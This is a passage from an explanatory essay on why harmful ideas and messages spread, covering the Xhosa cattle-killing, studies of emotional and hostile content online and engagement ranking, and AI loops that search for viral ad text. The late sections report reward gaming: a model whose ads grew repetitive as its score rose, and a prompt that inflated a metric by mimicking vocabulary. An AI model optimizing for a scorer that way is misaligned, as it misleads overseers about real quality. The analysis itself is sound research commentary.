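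Repeated illness also favours effective treatments. Someone who recovers quickly and falls ill again gets another chance to show the remedy to others, and has no reason to abandon it. But a treatment that prevents relapses loses some of this advantage, because its users are rarely sick. Bad remedies do best when most people would soon recover anyway and users are slow to abandon the remedy, for instance because it is customary or took effort to learn.

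Good remedies can also die out through bad luck. In the simplest version of the model, a new remedy that starts with one person and averages 1.5 converts per user still dies out two times in three, because its first few users may happen to convert nobody. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that this explains why most useful innovations among animals fail to spread.

The assumption that people copy remedies without judging them is doing most of the work. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that if people strongly preferred treatments that work, only those would spread. They defend the assumption by pointing out how much an observer would need to know, including whether the other person had the same illness and would have recovered without treatment. Results are much easier to see with tools or ways of finding food, and they expect fewer useless practices there. (Weak research methods could spread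 through science for a similar reason, if other scientists see the published papers but not the errors.)

The assumption seems reasonable for a cold but much less so for a broken leg. People can also ask each other what worked, though the answers suffer from many of the same problems. The evidence is also indirect. Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, but that figure includes both unsafe and ineffective products. Owners in many countries still burn the legs of lame horses, a practice thousands of years old, even though trials have found that it doesn't work. Both facts fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation in which patients and horses sometimes recover on their own and people credit the treatment.

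Tanaka and colleagues reject the explanation that useless remedies are selfish memes, because they think it would require people to prefer treatments that don't work. That inference seems hasty, because people need only prefer something else about the remedy, such as a convincing story or a dramatic procedure, and be bad at noticing that it fails. In the researchers' own model, ideas also spread for reasons other than their benefit to the people who hold them.

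### How much harm an idea can afford

In the formula for *R*, more harm always reduces spread if nothing else changes. But the features that cause harm may also attract recruits. A movement that tells members to give up their savings and spend every evening finding converts will probably grow faster than one that asks for an hour a month, but it will also exhaust more of its members.

Biologists call the equivalent problem for diseases the *virulence–transmission trade-off*. A germ that multiplies faster may infect more people per day, but it has fewer days to do so if it kills its host. A standard example is the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed more slowly had become more common, although they still killed most infected rabbits.

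To see how the trade-off could work for ideas, suppose that *b* is proportional to the square root of *h*, so that each further increase in harm brings in fewer extra recruits. Keep *d* at 0.1, and choose the scale so that the curve passes through the harmful idea from the first example:

- With *h* = 0.025, each carrier recruits 0.3 people a year for eight years, so *R* is 2.4.
- With *h* = 0.1, each carrier recruits 0.6 people a year for five years, so *R* is 3.
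- With *h* = 0.4, each carrier recruits 1.2 people a year for two years, so *R* is 2.4 again.

Selection among versions of this idea would favour the middle one, because milder versions recruit too slowly and more harmful ones lose their carriers too soon. Under the square-root rule, an idea spreads best when *h* equals *d*, so selection would favour more harm in fads that people would soon drop anyway than in beliefs that people hold for life.

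The optimum depends on how recruiting, *b*, changes with harm, *h*. If harm doesn't help recruiting, the optimal level of harm is zero. If *b* is proportional to *h*, *R* keeps rising with harm, so there is no intermediate optimum. The square root is a convenient choice, and there is little reason to think that real ideas follow it closely. The trade-off is therefore a good reason to expect that ideas which quickly destroy their carriers will be rare, but we can't use it to estimate how much harm the surviving ones do.

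This limit also doesn't protect people who don't carry the idea. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that the worst lasting ideologies have tended to direct their harm outward, with one group killing another. He expects the limit on harm to people to weaken further if ideas can spread mainly between AI systems.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

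Kulveit's title refers to a prophecy from 1856, when Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, reported a vision. She said that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. Many Xhosa believed her and killed about 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people then starved to death, and many survivors had to seek help from the colonists they had hoped to expel.

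Historians disagree about why the cattle-killing happened. Colonial officials claimed that Xhosa chiefs had planned it to push hungry followers into a war. Many Xhosa have instead blamed the British governor, Sir George Grey, whose colony gained land and labourers from the disaster. The historian Jeff Peires rejected both theories in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), although he held Grey responsible for exploiting the famine. He emphasised a lung disease that was already killing the cattle, and the mixing of Xhosa and Christian ideas about resurrection. He argued for Christian influence partly because Nongqawuse's uncle, Mhlakaza, had once been an Anglican clergyman's servant, but later historians have questioned whether the uncle and the servant were the same man.

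Killing a herd looks like a smaller sacrifice when disease seems likely to kill it anyway. The belief could also survive a failed prediction. When the promised day passed without a resurrection, believers could blame those who had refused to kill their cattle. This put pressure on the people who were behaving most sensibly, and the killing went on for months.

Kulveit sees the case as an example of the limit on harm, since the belief "died with the community that it destroyed". One reader objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million. The belief disappeared even though most of its carriers survived, so the deaths can't be the main reason it ended. The prophecy set a date for a visible event, but the event never happened, and by then there were few cattle left to kill. In the model, *h* was large mainly because survivors stopped believing.

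A vaguer prophecy, or one about the afterlife, could have lasted longer while doing the same damage. The limit also took effect only after the famine. Selection eventually removes an idea like this from the population but doesn't prevent its initial spread.

### Competition between groups

Harmful ideas may also decline because groups that hold them do worse than their neighbours. In Boyd and Richerson's theory of *cultural group selection*, as Maynard Smith recounts it, people copy whatever most of their group does, so members of a group stay similar to each other and different from outsiders. Groups whose customs help them survive in the long run can then outlast the rest, and their customs become more common.

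Competition between groups can limit an idea's harm to the group while increasing its harm to members. Boyd and Richerson's chapter on the subject opens with the Japanese kamikaze pilots of the Second World War, whose beliefs led them to die for their country. When a belief that sends a few members to their deaths helps the group win, this competition favours it. The same process can favour cruelty to outsiders.

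Maynard Smith thought the argument was logically sound but doubted that it was necessary or sufficient. People often cooperate for simpler reasons. He paid his taxes because the state would punish him if he didn't, and he could rationally vote for a system that made everyone pay. He also thought that most terrorists don't help themselves, their group or its cause, and that the theory might not be enough to explain their fanaticism.

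Competition between groups is probably also a slow and unreliable check on harmful ideas. It depends on groups staying different long enough for some to flourish and others to fail, but a harmful idea that spreads easily will reach the successful groups too. A group can also fail for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, such as a drought or a better-armed neighbour.

### Checking what other people say

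The limits described so far apply after people have adopted an idea, but people can also reject an idea before adopting it. In 2010 Sperber, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and several colleagues introduced the term *epistemic vigilance* for the ways people guard against misinformation from others. People consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they compare what the speaker says with what they already believe.

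The evolutionary argument for vigilance is that communication has to benefit listeners on average. If speakers could routinely harm listeners by misleading them, people who ignored speakers would do better, and eventually nobody would listen. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume, and that many of the false beliefs they do accept have little effect on their behaviour. Someone may repeat a rumour about a criminal conspiracy but never call the police, because they don't believe it in the way they would believe that their house was on fire.

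People's vigilance about what others tell them is a serious problem for Dawkins's picture of brains that readily obey whatever instructions they receive. Even children, by about the age of four, tend to trust people who have given them accurate information over people who have made mistakes. In the model, vigilance lowers *b*, especially for ideas that look harmful or implausible.

But like the sociobiologists' argument about culture, the evolutionary argument is about averages. People can benefit from listening in general and still adopt some ideas that ruin them. The Xhosa prophecy is an awkward case for Mercier, because believers acted on it and doing so did them enormous harm. But it fit much of what they already believed, and the cattle disease made it more plausible, so they may have been as vigilant as usual and still reached the wrong conclusion.

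Vigilance also depends on what people can observe. A villager can easily reject a hunting method that never catches anything, but may have no good way to tell whether a fever remedy works. If people reject ideas they can see are harmful, the harmful ideas that remain common will tend to be those whose harm is slow, hard to trace or easy to blame on something else.

### Are religions parasitic?

Religion was Dawkins's main example of a virus of the mind. Believers may give it much of their time and money, and sometimes their lives. Dawkins wondered whether some doctrines succeed because they are hard to believe, since accepting something absurd is a convincing way to show devotion.

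His point that most children follow their parents' religion partly weakens his argument. If a religion spreads mainly from parents to children, it spreads more when believers raise more children who survive to raise their own. Selection should then favour religions that help families, or at least don't harm them much. Huntington's disease, his comparison for inherited religion, can persist because it usually appears after people have had children. A belief passed down in families could similarly harm older people and spread almost as well, but it would spread less if it seriously harmed young parents or their children.

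The theologian Alister McGrath objects to comparing religion to a virus, citing a review of 100 studies, 79% of which reported that religion had a positive effect on well-being. But most studies of this kind are observational. Healthy, sociable people may find it easier to attend services, and the benefit may come from seeing a group of friends every week. Even if religion does improve well-being on average, it may badly harm some believers.

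Blackmore had defended the idea of religion as a virus for years, but in a 2010 article for The Guardian she wrote that she had been wrong. She changed her mind after hearing evidence at a conference on explaining religion that religious people have more children, along with research linking religion to happiness, health and cooperation. She concluded that "virus" doesn't fit something that often helps its carriers, although she still thought that religions were memeplexes and could do harm.

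Having more children helps spread believers' genes, and it helps spread the religion if the children stay in it, but it doesn't show that the parents are better off. Happiness and health are better measures of that, but it's also hardest to tell whether religion causes them.

Some evidence also suggests that demanding rules help groups. The anthropologist Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, for example by restricting what they could eat, wear or own, tended to last longer. Sosis and Bressler found no such pattern among secular communes. One explanation is that demanding rules drive away people who aren't committed, so the remaining members can trust each other. A rule that looks like a pure burden may then benefit the people who follow it. But a commune can also last because its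 members find it hard to leave, so its survival is only weak evidence that they are happy.

Religion is too broad a category to judge as simply helpful or harmful. It is fairer to compare people who follow a particular practice with similar people who don't, counting those who left or died. A weekly communal meal would probably turn out to help people, while a rule against blood transfusions would probably turn out to harm those who need one. The same religion can include both, and the friendships people form over the meal may keep them following the rule.

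## What makes people and platforms pass a message on

Harm to carriers mostly affects how long people keep an idea. How fast the idea spreads to new people depends more on whether those who come across it pass it on, and whether anyone sees it when they do. In a conversation the listener is already there, but a social media platform has far more posts than anyone could read. So for a message to spread there, people have to choose to share it, and the ranking system has to place it high enough in other users' feeds to be seen.

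The effects of the two filters multiply. Count the people who share a post as its carriers, and suppose that each share makes the post available to *F* followers who haven't seen it. The ranking system shows it to a fraction *v* of them, and a fraction *p* of those who see it share it in turn. Then

*R* = *F* × *v* × *p*

With 200 followers, a *v* of 10% and a *p* of 4%, *R* is 0.8 and the post dies out. If people are slightly keener to share it and *p* rises to 5%, *R* is 1. If the system also shows it to 12% of followers instead of 10%, *R* is 1.2 and the post goes viral.

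Ranking by engagement makes *v* depend on *p*, because the system favours posts it predicts people will react to. If *v* rose in proportion to *p*, *R* would rise with the square of *p*, and a post that people were 12% more likely to share would have an *R* about 25% higher. Real ranking systems are more complicated, but they should also tend to widen the gap between posts that get reactions and posts that don't.

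### Emotion and the decision to share

Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, proposed that urban legends go through *emotional selection*, in which people keep and retell stories that reliably provoke a feeling such as fear, anger or disgust, whether or not they are true. For example, in a 1985 ABC News poll, 60% of parents worried that their children might become victims of sabotaged Halloween sweets. When the sociologist Joel Best investigated every incident reported since 1958, he found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes.

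Heath and colleagues tested the idea on disgust, which they considered the least intuitive case. The more a legend disgusted people, the more willing they were to pass it on, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as truth. The researchers then wrote versions of randomly sampled legends that varied in how disgusting they were, and people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version of each. Finally, they counted disgusting motifs, such as somebody eating contaminated food, in existing legends. Legends with more of these motifs had spread more widely across websites that collect urban legends.

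The rewritten legends are the best evidence that disgust itself matters, because the basic story stayed the same. But people only said what they would pass on. The websites record real copying, though the people who run them may be unusually fond of disgusting stories.

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011), Berger and Milkman tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008, of which 20% made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Coders rated a random sample of 2,566 articles for how much awe, anger, anxiety and sadness they evoked. The researchers controlled for how useful, interesting and surprising each article was, how long it spent in prominent positions on the home page, and how famous its author was.

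Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the New York Times most-emailed list, and sad articles were less likely to. Berger and Milkman attribute this to *arousal*, the degree to which an emotion prepares the body for action. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger makes people want to act, and sharing an article is one way to do so. An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average had 34% higher odds of making the list, which would raise a 20% chance to about 25%. In laboratory experiments, the researchers also varied the emotion directly and found that arousal accounted for its effect on sharing.

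Those three months included a banking crisis and a presidential election, and one of the articles that scored high on anger was about Wall Street bonuses, so some of the apparent effect of anger may come from what people were angry about. Emotion may also matter less for pictures. *New research suggests memorable images are more likely to go viral online* (Steimer, 2025) describes work in which Wilma Bainbridge's laboratory at the University of Chicago argues that memorability affects an image's virality more than emotion does.

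### Which words go with more shares

Most later research counts words in social media posts, because a computer can do this for millions of them. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called *moral contagion*.

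Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original result from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects ranging from COVID-19 to Brexit. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of the six. They could add the original study's control variables only for those two collections. When they did, the effect disappeared in the COVID-19 tweets but remained in the tweets about the Mueller report.

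They then ran a deliberately absurd test, counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. In four of the six collections, tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets. In five of the six, the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did on their own. The letters are not a plausible reason to share a tweet, so they presumably stand in for something else about the tweets or their authors. Moral-emotional words might do the same.

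Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a much larger replication. They registered their plan in advance, analysed 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an increase of 12%. These results mostly settle whether the pattern recurs, but more data of the same kind can't show what causes it, because it can't separate the words from the topics, authors and moments that go with them.

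Random assignment deals with part of this problem. Claire Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), used old tests from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. The archive contained about 105,000 headline variations, which visitors saw more than 370 million times. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, or three to four more clicks per 10,000 views, since only about 1.5% of views led to a click. The story and the mix of visitors were the same for each version, but headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways. People may also click on a negative headline without wanting to send it to their friends.

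The largest effect of this kind comes from words about political opponents. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing", and controlled for factors such as each account's number of followers. The table compares their averages with those of the other studies. It also includes *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* (2022), which covered tweets mentioning research articles about COVID-19.

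| What the researchers counted | Where | Change per additional word or letter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to political opponents | News and Congress posts | 67% more shares | Rathje and colleagues |
| Negative words | News and Congress posts | 14% more shares | Rathje and colleagues |
| Moral-emotional words | 27 studies combined | 12% more shares | Brady and colleagues, 2025 |
| Positive words | News and Congress posts | 5% fewer shares | Rathje and colleagues |
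| Positive words | Tweets about COVID-19 research | 7.5% more retweets | *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion* |
| Negative words | Upworthy headlines | 2.3% more clicks | Robertson and colleagues |
| The letters X, Y and Z | #MeToo tweets | 13% more retweets | Burton and colleagues |

The figure for opponents is an average, and it differed widely between news organisations (41%) and members of Congress (99%). References to a writer's own side had no clear effect on shares. Posts about opponents also drew many more "angry" reactions on Facebook, which suggests that hostility was part of their appeal.

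But the word lists measure mentions of opponents, which need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts from liberal news organisations simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. People would have shared that news however politely it was worded. The data are also correlational and come mostly from the years before the 2020 election, when American politics was unusually bitter.

People passed on hostile stories long before social media. Heath and colleagues recount that during the 1943 race riot in Detroit, a rumour spread that white sailors had thrown a black baby off a bridge. Another rumour was that black people had thrown a white baby off the same bridge. The two differed mainly in who was to blame, and each suited the people repeating it.

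Most of these effects are small. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares might get 112 with one more moral-emotional word. The typical tweet gets no retweets, while a few get 100,000, so even a 67% increase is tiny compared with the differences between posts. Who posts something, when they post it and luck can easily matter more, so a writer can't reliably make a post go viral by adding an angry adjective. Small advantages matter more to selection, because it works on millions of posts and a phrase that helps one post spread can be reused in many others.

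An effect can also reverse from one setting to another. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, reviewed the field and found that unpleasant, high-arousal content spreads best in most studies, both online and in gossip. But they list exceptions, including science findings and tweets about archaeology, where positive content did better. On Twitter in Spain, affection for one's own party spread more efficiently than hatred of other parties. In Ukraine, hostility to the other side predicted sharing more strongly than solidarity with one's own side before the Russian invasion, but solidarity was the stronger predictor afterwards.

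*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found similar limits on moral contagion on Chinese social media. Moral-emotional language spread widely when a discussion blamed individuals, but the effect weakened or even reversed when the subject was a structural problem of government. Acerbi (2026) compares findings about what spreads online to the *content biases* studied in cultural evolution, which are preferences for some ideas over others because of their content. If the findings do reflect such biases, the biases seem to depend a lot on what people are worried about at the time.

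### Does false news spread differently?

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published the best-known study of falsehood online, *The spread of true and false news online*, in 2018. They traced how stories investigated by fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. About three million people tweeted or retweeted these stories, in about 126,000 *cascades*, each made up of an original tweet and all the retweets descended from it.

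False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, controlling for account features such as age and number of followers. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories also tended to be more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. Automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, so the difference came mainly from people.

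False cascades also ran deeper, meaning that they included longer chains of one person retweeting another. This might suggest that false news spreads differently, perhaps from friend to friend instead of from a few famous accounts to their followers.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared cascades of false news with cascades of true news of the same size, and found that the differences in shape almost vanished. Big cascades tend to be deeper than small ones whatever they are about, and false news had more of the big ones. The simplest explanation is that false stories spread in the same way as true ones but are a bit more infectious.

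A slightly more infectious story can spread to many more people. If each person who shares a story leads an average of *R* others to share it, and *R* is below 1, a cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*) people on average. That is 10 people when *R* is 0.90 and 20 when *R* is 0.95, so raising *R* by less than 6% doubles the average cascade.

This reanalysis does not change the original finding about size. It matters because platforms could have looked for a distinctive way that false stories spread, but a false story that spreads just like a popular true one is hard to detect from the pattern of its retweets.

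The 70% figure applies only to stories that somebody thought worth fact-checking, which excludes nearly all ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results from a second sample that the fact-checking organisations had not covered, but that sample also consisted of contested rumours. A more likely explanation than a preference for falsehood itself is that someone making up a story can choose whatever details are most surprising or disgusting, while someone reporting a real event is limited to what happened.

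### What ranking by engagement adds

A study of retweets can't easily separate people's choices from the effects of the ranking system, because people can only share what they see. They also choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might just reflect a taste for angry accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to separate these influences.

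In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Around that time, the ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, covering the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

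The ranking system selected tweets that were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, participants felt somewhat worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

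Overall, people rated the tweets the system chose only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so greater use was a poor sign that people were getting the tweets they said they wanted.

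The audit's participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also rated every tweet, including ones they could normally have scrolled past. The audit measured feelings immediately after reading, and longer experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on hostility between parties. But the comparison may understate the long-run effect of ranking, because if people have learned to write angrier tweets to get more engagement, the chronological feed is angrier too.

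*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) estimated an amplification of about −88% for tweets that got no likes, which suggests how strongly ranking can affect visibility. The estimate is partly circular, because the researchers counted likes weeks later, and a tweet that the system hides has little chance of getting any. But the same circularity exists on the platform, where a post that gets early reactions reaches more people, who can then react to it too.

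More recent evidence suggests that the kind of engagement matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. The researchers asked each person how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and compared each person's order of priorities with the values in their feed. A score of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

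Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking system amplified were slightly opposed to their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X's published code from 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Someone who keeps arguing with posts they hate may therefore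 get more of them.

This explanation fits the data, but the researchers have not tested it in an experiment. The engagement data they labelled for values were also limited, with only 961 events from 149 people.

### Why people share things they say should not spread

Rathje and Van Bavel call the gap between what people share and what they approve of the *paradox of virality*. In a representative survey of 511 Americans, people said that hostile and negative content goes viral on social media but shouldn't, and that accurate, positive and nuanced content should spread instead.

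One explanation is that people are wrong about what they want, or too embarrassed to admit it. Many economists trust what people do more than what they say, and Facebook has argued that its feed shows people what they want to see. Rathje and Van Bavel reply that 70% of smokers say they want to quit, and we don't usually conclude from their smoking that they are lying. People also slow down to look at car crashes, but they don't want more crashes.

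This is a good reason not to treat every click as a preference, but surveys have problems too, because hardly anyone will tell a researcher that they want less accuracy and more abuse. Milli and colleagues avoided some of this by asking about particular tweets, and found a much smaller gap than the survey would suggest. People were unhappy with the political tweets the ranking system chose, but not with its choices in general.

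Part of the gap may also arise because people who share a lot are not typical. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. A small group of sharers could produce the gap in the following way. Suppose 1,000 people see two posts, one hostile and one pleasant. The hostile post appeals to 50 enthusiasts, 40% of whom share it, and the other 950 people dislike it and don't share it. The pleasant post appeals to those 950, but only 1% of them share it. The hostile post gets 20 shares and the pleasant one gets about 10, although 95% of readers prefer the pleasant one and nobody shares a post they dislike.

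There is some evidence that a tweet can get many likes from only a small part of its audience. Hostile tweets got more likes in total but fewer likes per retweet, and human judges tended to disapprove of tweets with a low ratio of likes to retweets. Total engagement doesn't show how widely a message is liked, so an AI system that learned from it could mistake many likes for broad approval.

People may also mean different things when they share and when they answer a survey. Someone who posts an attack on the other party may sincerely believe that political abuse should not spread, while thinking of the other party's abuse. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less hostile overall. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks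 on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

They also tried ranking the less hostile tweet higher when someone had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. The test covered only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement system had chosen, so a platform with thousands of posts to choose from might get a different result.

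## How AI searches for messages that spread

A small advantage in wording does little for someone writing one post, but it helps someone who can try thousands of versions and keep the best much more. Language models have made it easy to write that many versions, but somebody still has to find out which would spread.

### The search loop

Most automated searches for better messages follow the same steps:

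1. A language model writes several versions of a message, such as an ad, a headline or a campaign speech.
2. A scorer rates each version. The scorer can be a program trained on past clicks or shares, a simulated audience, or a group of real users who see different versions at random.
3. The program keeps the versions with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The program uses the winners to get better versions. It can ask the model to rewrite them and return to step 2, or it can retrain the model to write more like the winners from the start.

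Rewriting improves one message, while retraining affects everything the model writes afterwards, including what it writes for other people.

Versions of this loop are older than chatbots. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes many earlier systems that used *reinforcement learning* to get more clicks on ads. This method trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a high score. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues used pairs of similar ads whose click rates differed by more than 10% to train a model to rewrite ads.

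### Training on Facebook clicks

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest alternative versions of their ad text. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run, and Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a new model for this tool on records of what people had clicked.

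Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image and target audience. The researchers turned these records into about 7 million pairs of texts and trained a scorer to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to write text that scored well. That model is small and old by 2026 standards.

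From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated a set of chosen ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate about 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The true improvement could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

Both groups had an AI model, so the experiment did not compare AdLlama with a human copywriter. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the delivery system more versions to choose from rather than from better writing. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on. They did not report whether the new ads were more or less accurate than the old ones.

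### What testing costs

A copywriter can run the same loop by hand. Suppose she writes ten versions of an ad in an afternoon and tests them on live users. She needs about 120,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a click rate of 3.3% from one of 3.1% at the usual 5% significance level. If the ad gets 100,000 views a day, testing all ten takes 12 days.

A language model could write 1,000 versions in minutes, but testing them in the same way would take 120 million views and more than three years. Dropping the obvious losers early could shorten the test. Most of the delay would still come from testing, so writing the versions faster barely reduces it.

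The main savings in time and money come from simulating the audience instead of recruiting people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had 20 simulated shoppers choose between sales pitches for 1,024 products, making about 20,000 choices in all. Training a model on the results took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. To test some of the pitches on people, they later recruited 40 participants at $12 an hour and got 925 usable choices.

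Replacing the audience helps only if the substitute picks roughly the same winners as real people would.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose that versions of a message vary in how well they would really spread, and that this variation follows a bell curve. The best of *n* versions will then, on average, lie some number of standard deviations above the mean, and that number depends only on *n*. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for up to 100 million versions:

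expected best ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

The best of 10 versions is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. Going from a thousand versions to a million therefore adds about as much as going from ten to a thousand, even though it multiplies the number of versions by 1,000 instead of 100.

These figures assume that the scorer can identify the best version. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores and real spread, so that *r* is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. Part of any very high score is luck. A version that scores 3 standard deviations above average will, on average, be only 3*r* standard deviations above average in real spread. So the expected real gain from a search is

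*r* × (expected best of *n*)

Meta's scorer picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores and click rates both follow bell curves, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.22. The table gives the expected real gain in standard deviations.

| Versions tried | Perfect scorer | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
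| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

At an *r* of 0.22, searching a million versions achieves about as much as picking the best of four with a perfect scorer. Doubling *r* would double the gain for any number of versions. Without a better scorer, doubling the gain from 1,000 versions would take more than ten billion versions, according to the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The scorer's accuracy is therefore the main limit once versions are easy to produce.

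The 57% figure probably understates how good Meta's scorer was. Some texts in the data had as few as 2,000 views, and with that few, a text with a true click rate of 3.1% will often have a measured rate as low as 2.7% or as high as 3.5%. In some pairs, the better text presumably lost by chance, which no scorer could have predicted.

A small gain can still matter for a message that is already close to going viral. Suppose the versions of a message have an average *R* of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a perfect scorer, the best of ten has an *R* of about 0.85 and dies out, while the best of 1,000 has an *R* of about 1.02 and goes viral. With a scorer whose *r* is 0.22, even choosing from a million versions would raise *R* to only about 0.81. If the average were 0.95, the same weak scorer would push *R* above 1 with 1,000 versions.

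Repeating the loop can get around the limit on a single search. If the model's rewrites of a winner vary around the winner's score rather than the original average, each round starts where the last one finished. Ten rounds of 100 versions could then produce a much higher-scoring message than one round of 1,000. But most rewrites of an unusually good message will probably be worse than it, and the model will eventually run out of improvements. More rounds also give the scorer's mistakes more chances to build up.

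### When the scorer's mistakes have a pattern

The formula treats the scorer's mistakes as random noise. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a search with such a scorer selects partly for noise, so real quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score.

Real quality can fall if the scorer's mistakes have a pattern. A scorer that slightly overrates long ads will keep rewarding a model for making them longer. Jiang and colleagues had to add a penalty for length because their model tended to write too much. After enough training, its ads became irrelevant or repetitive even as its score kept rising. They caught this by using a second scorer trained on different data and having people compare a small number of ads. They then chose a version of the model from before the problem got bad.

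An imperfect scorer doesn't always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same amount to every score, which makes every score wrong but still ranks the outputs perfectly. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found that as a search goes on, real quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the scorer's mistakes relate to the outputs that the search favours.

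It also recounts a case from Wahi (2026) in which a change to a prompt raised a measure called "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, while the system identified defects no more precisely. A search for viral posts could go wrong similarly if its scorer learned that popular posts contain certain words, when people shared those posts because of who wrote them.

### Predicting shares on X

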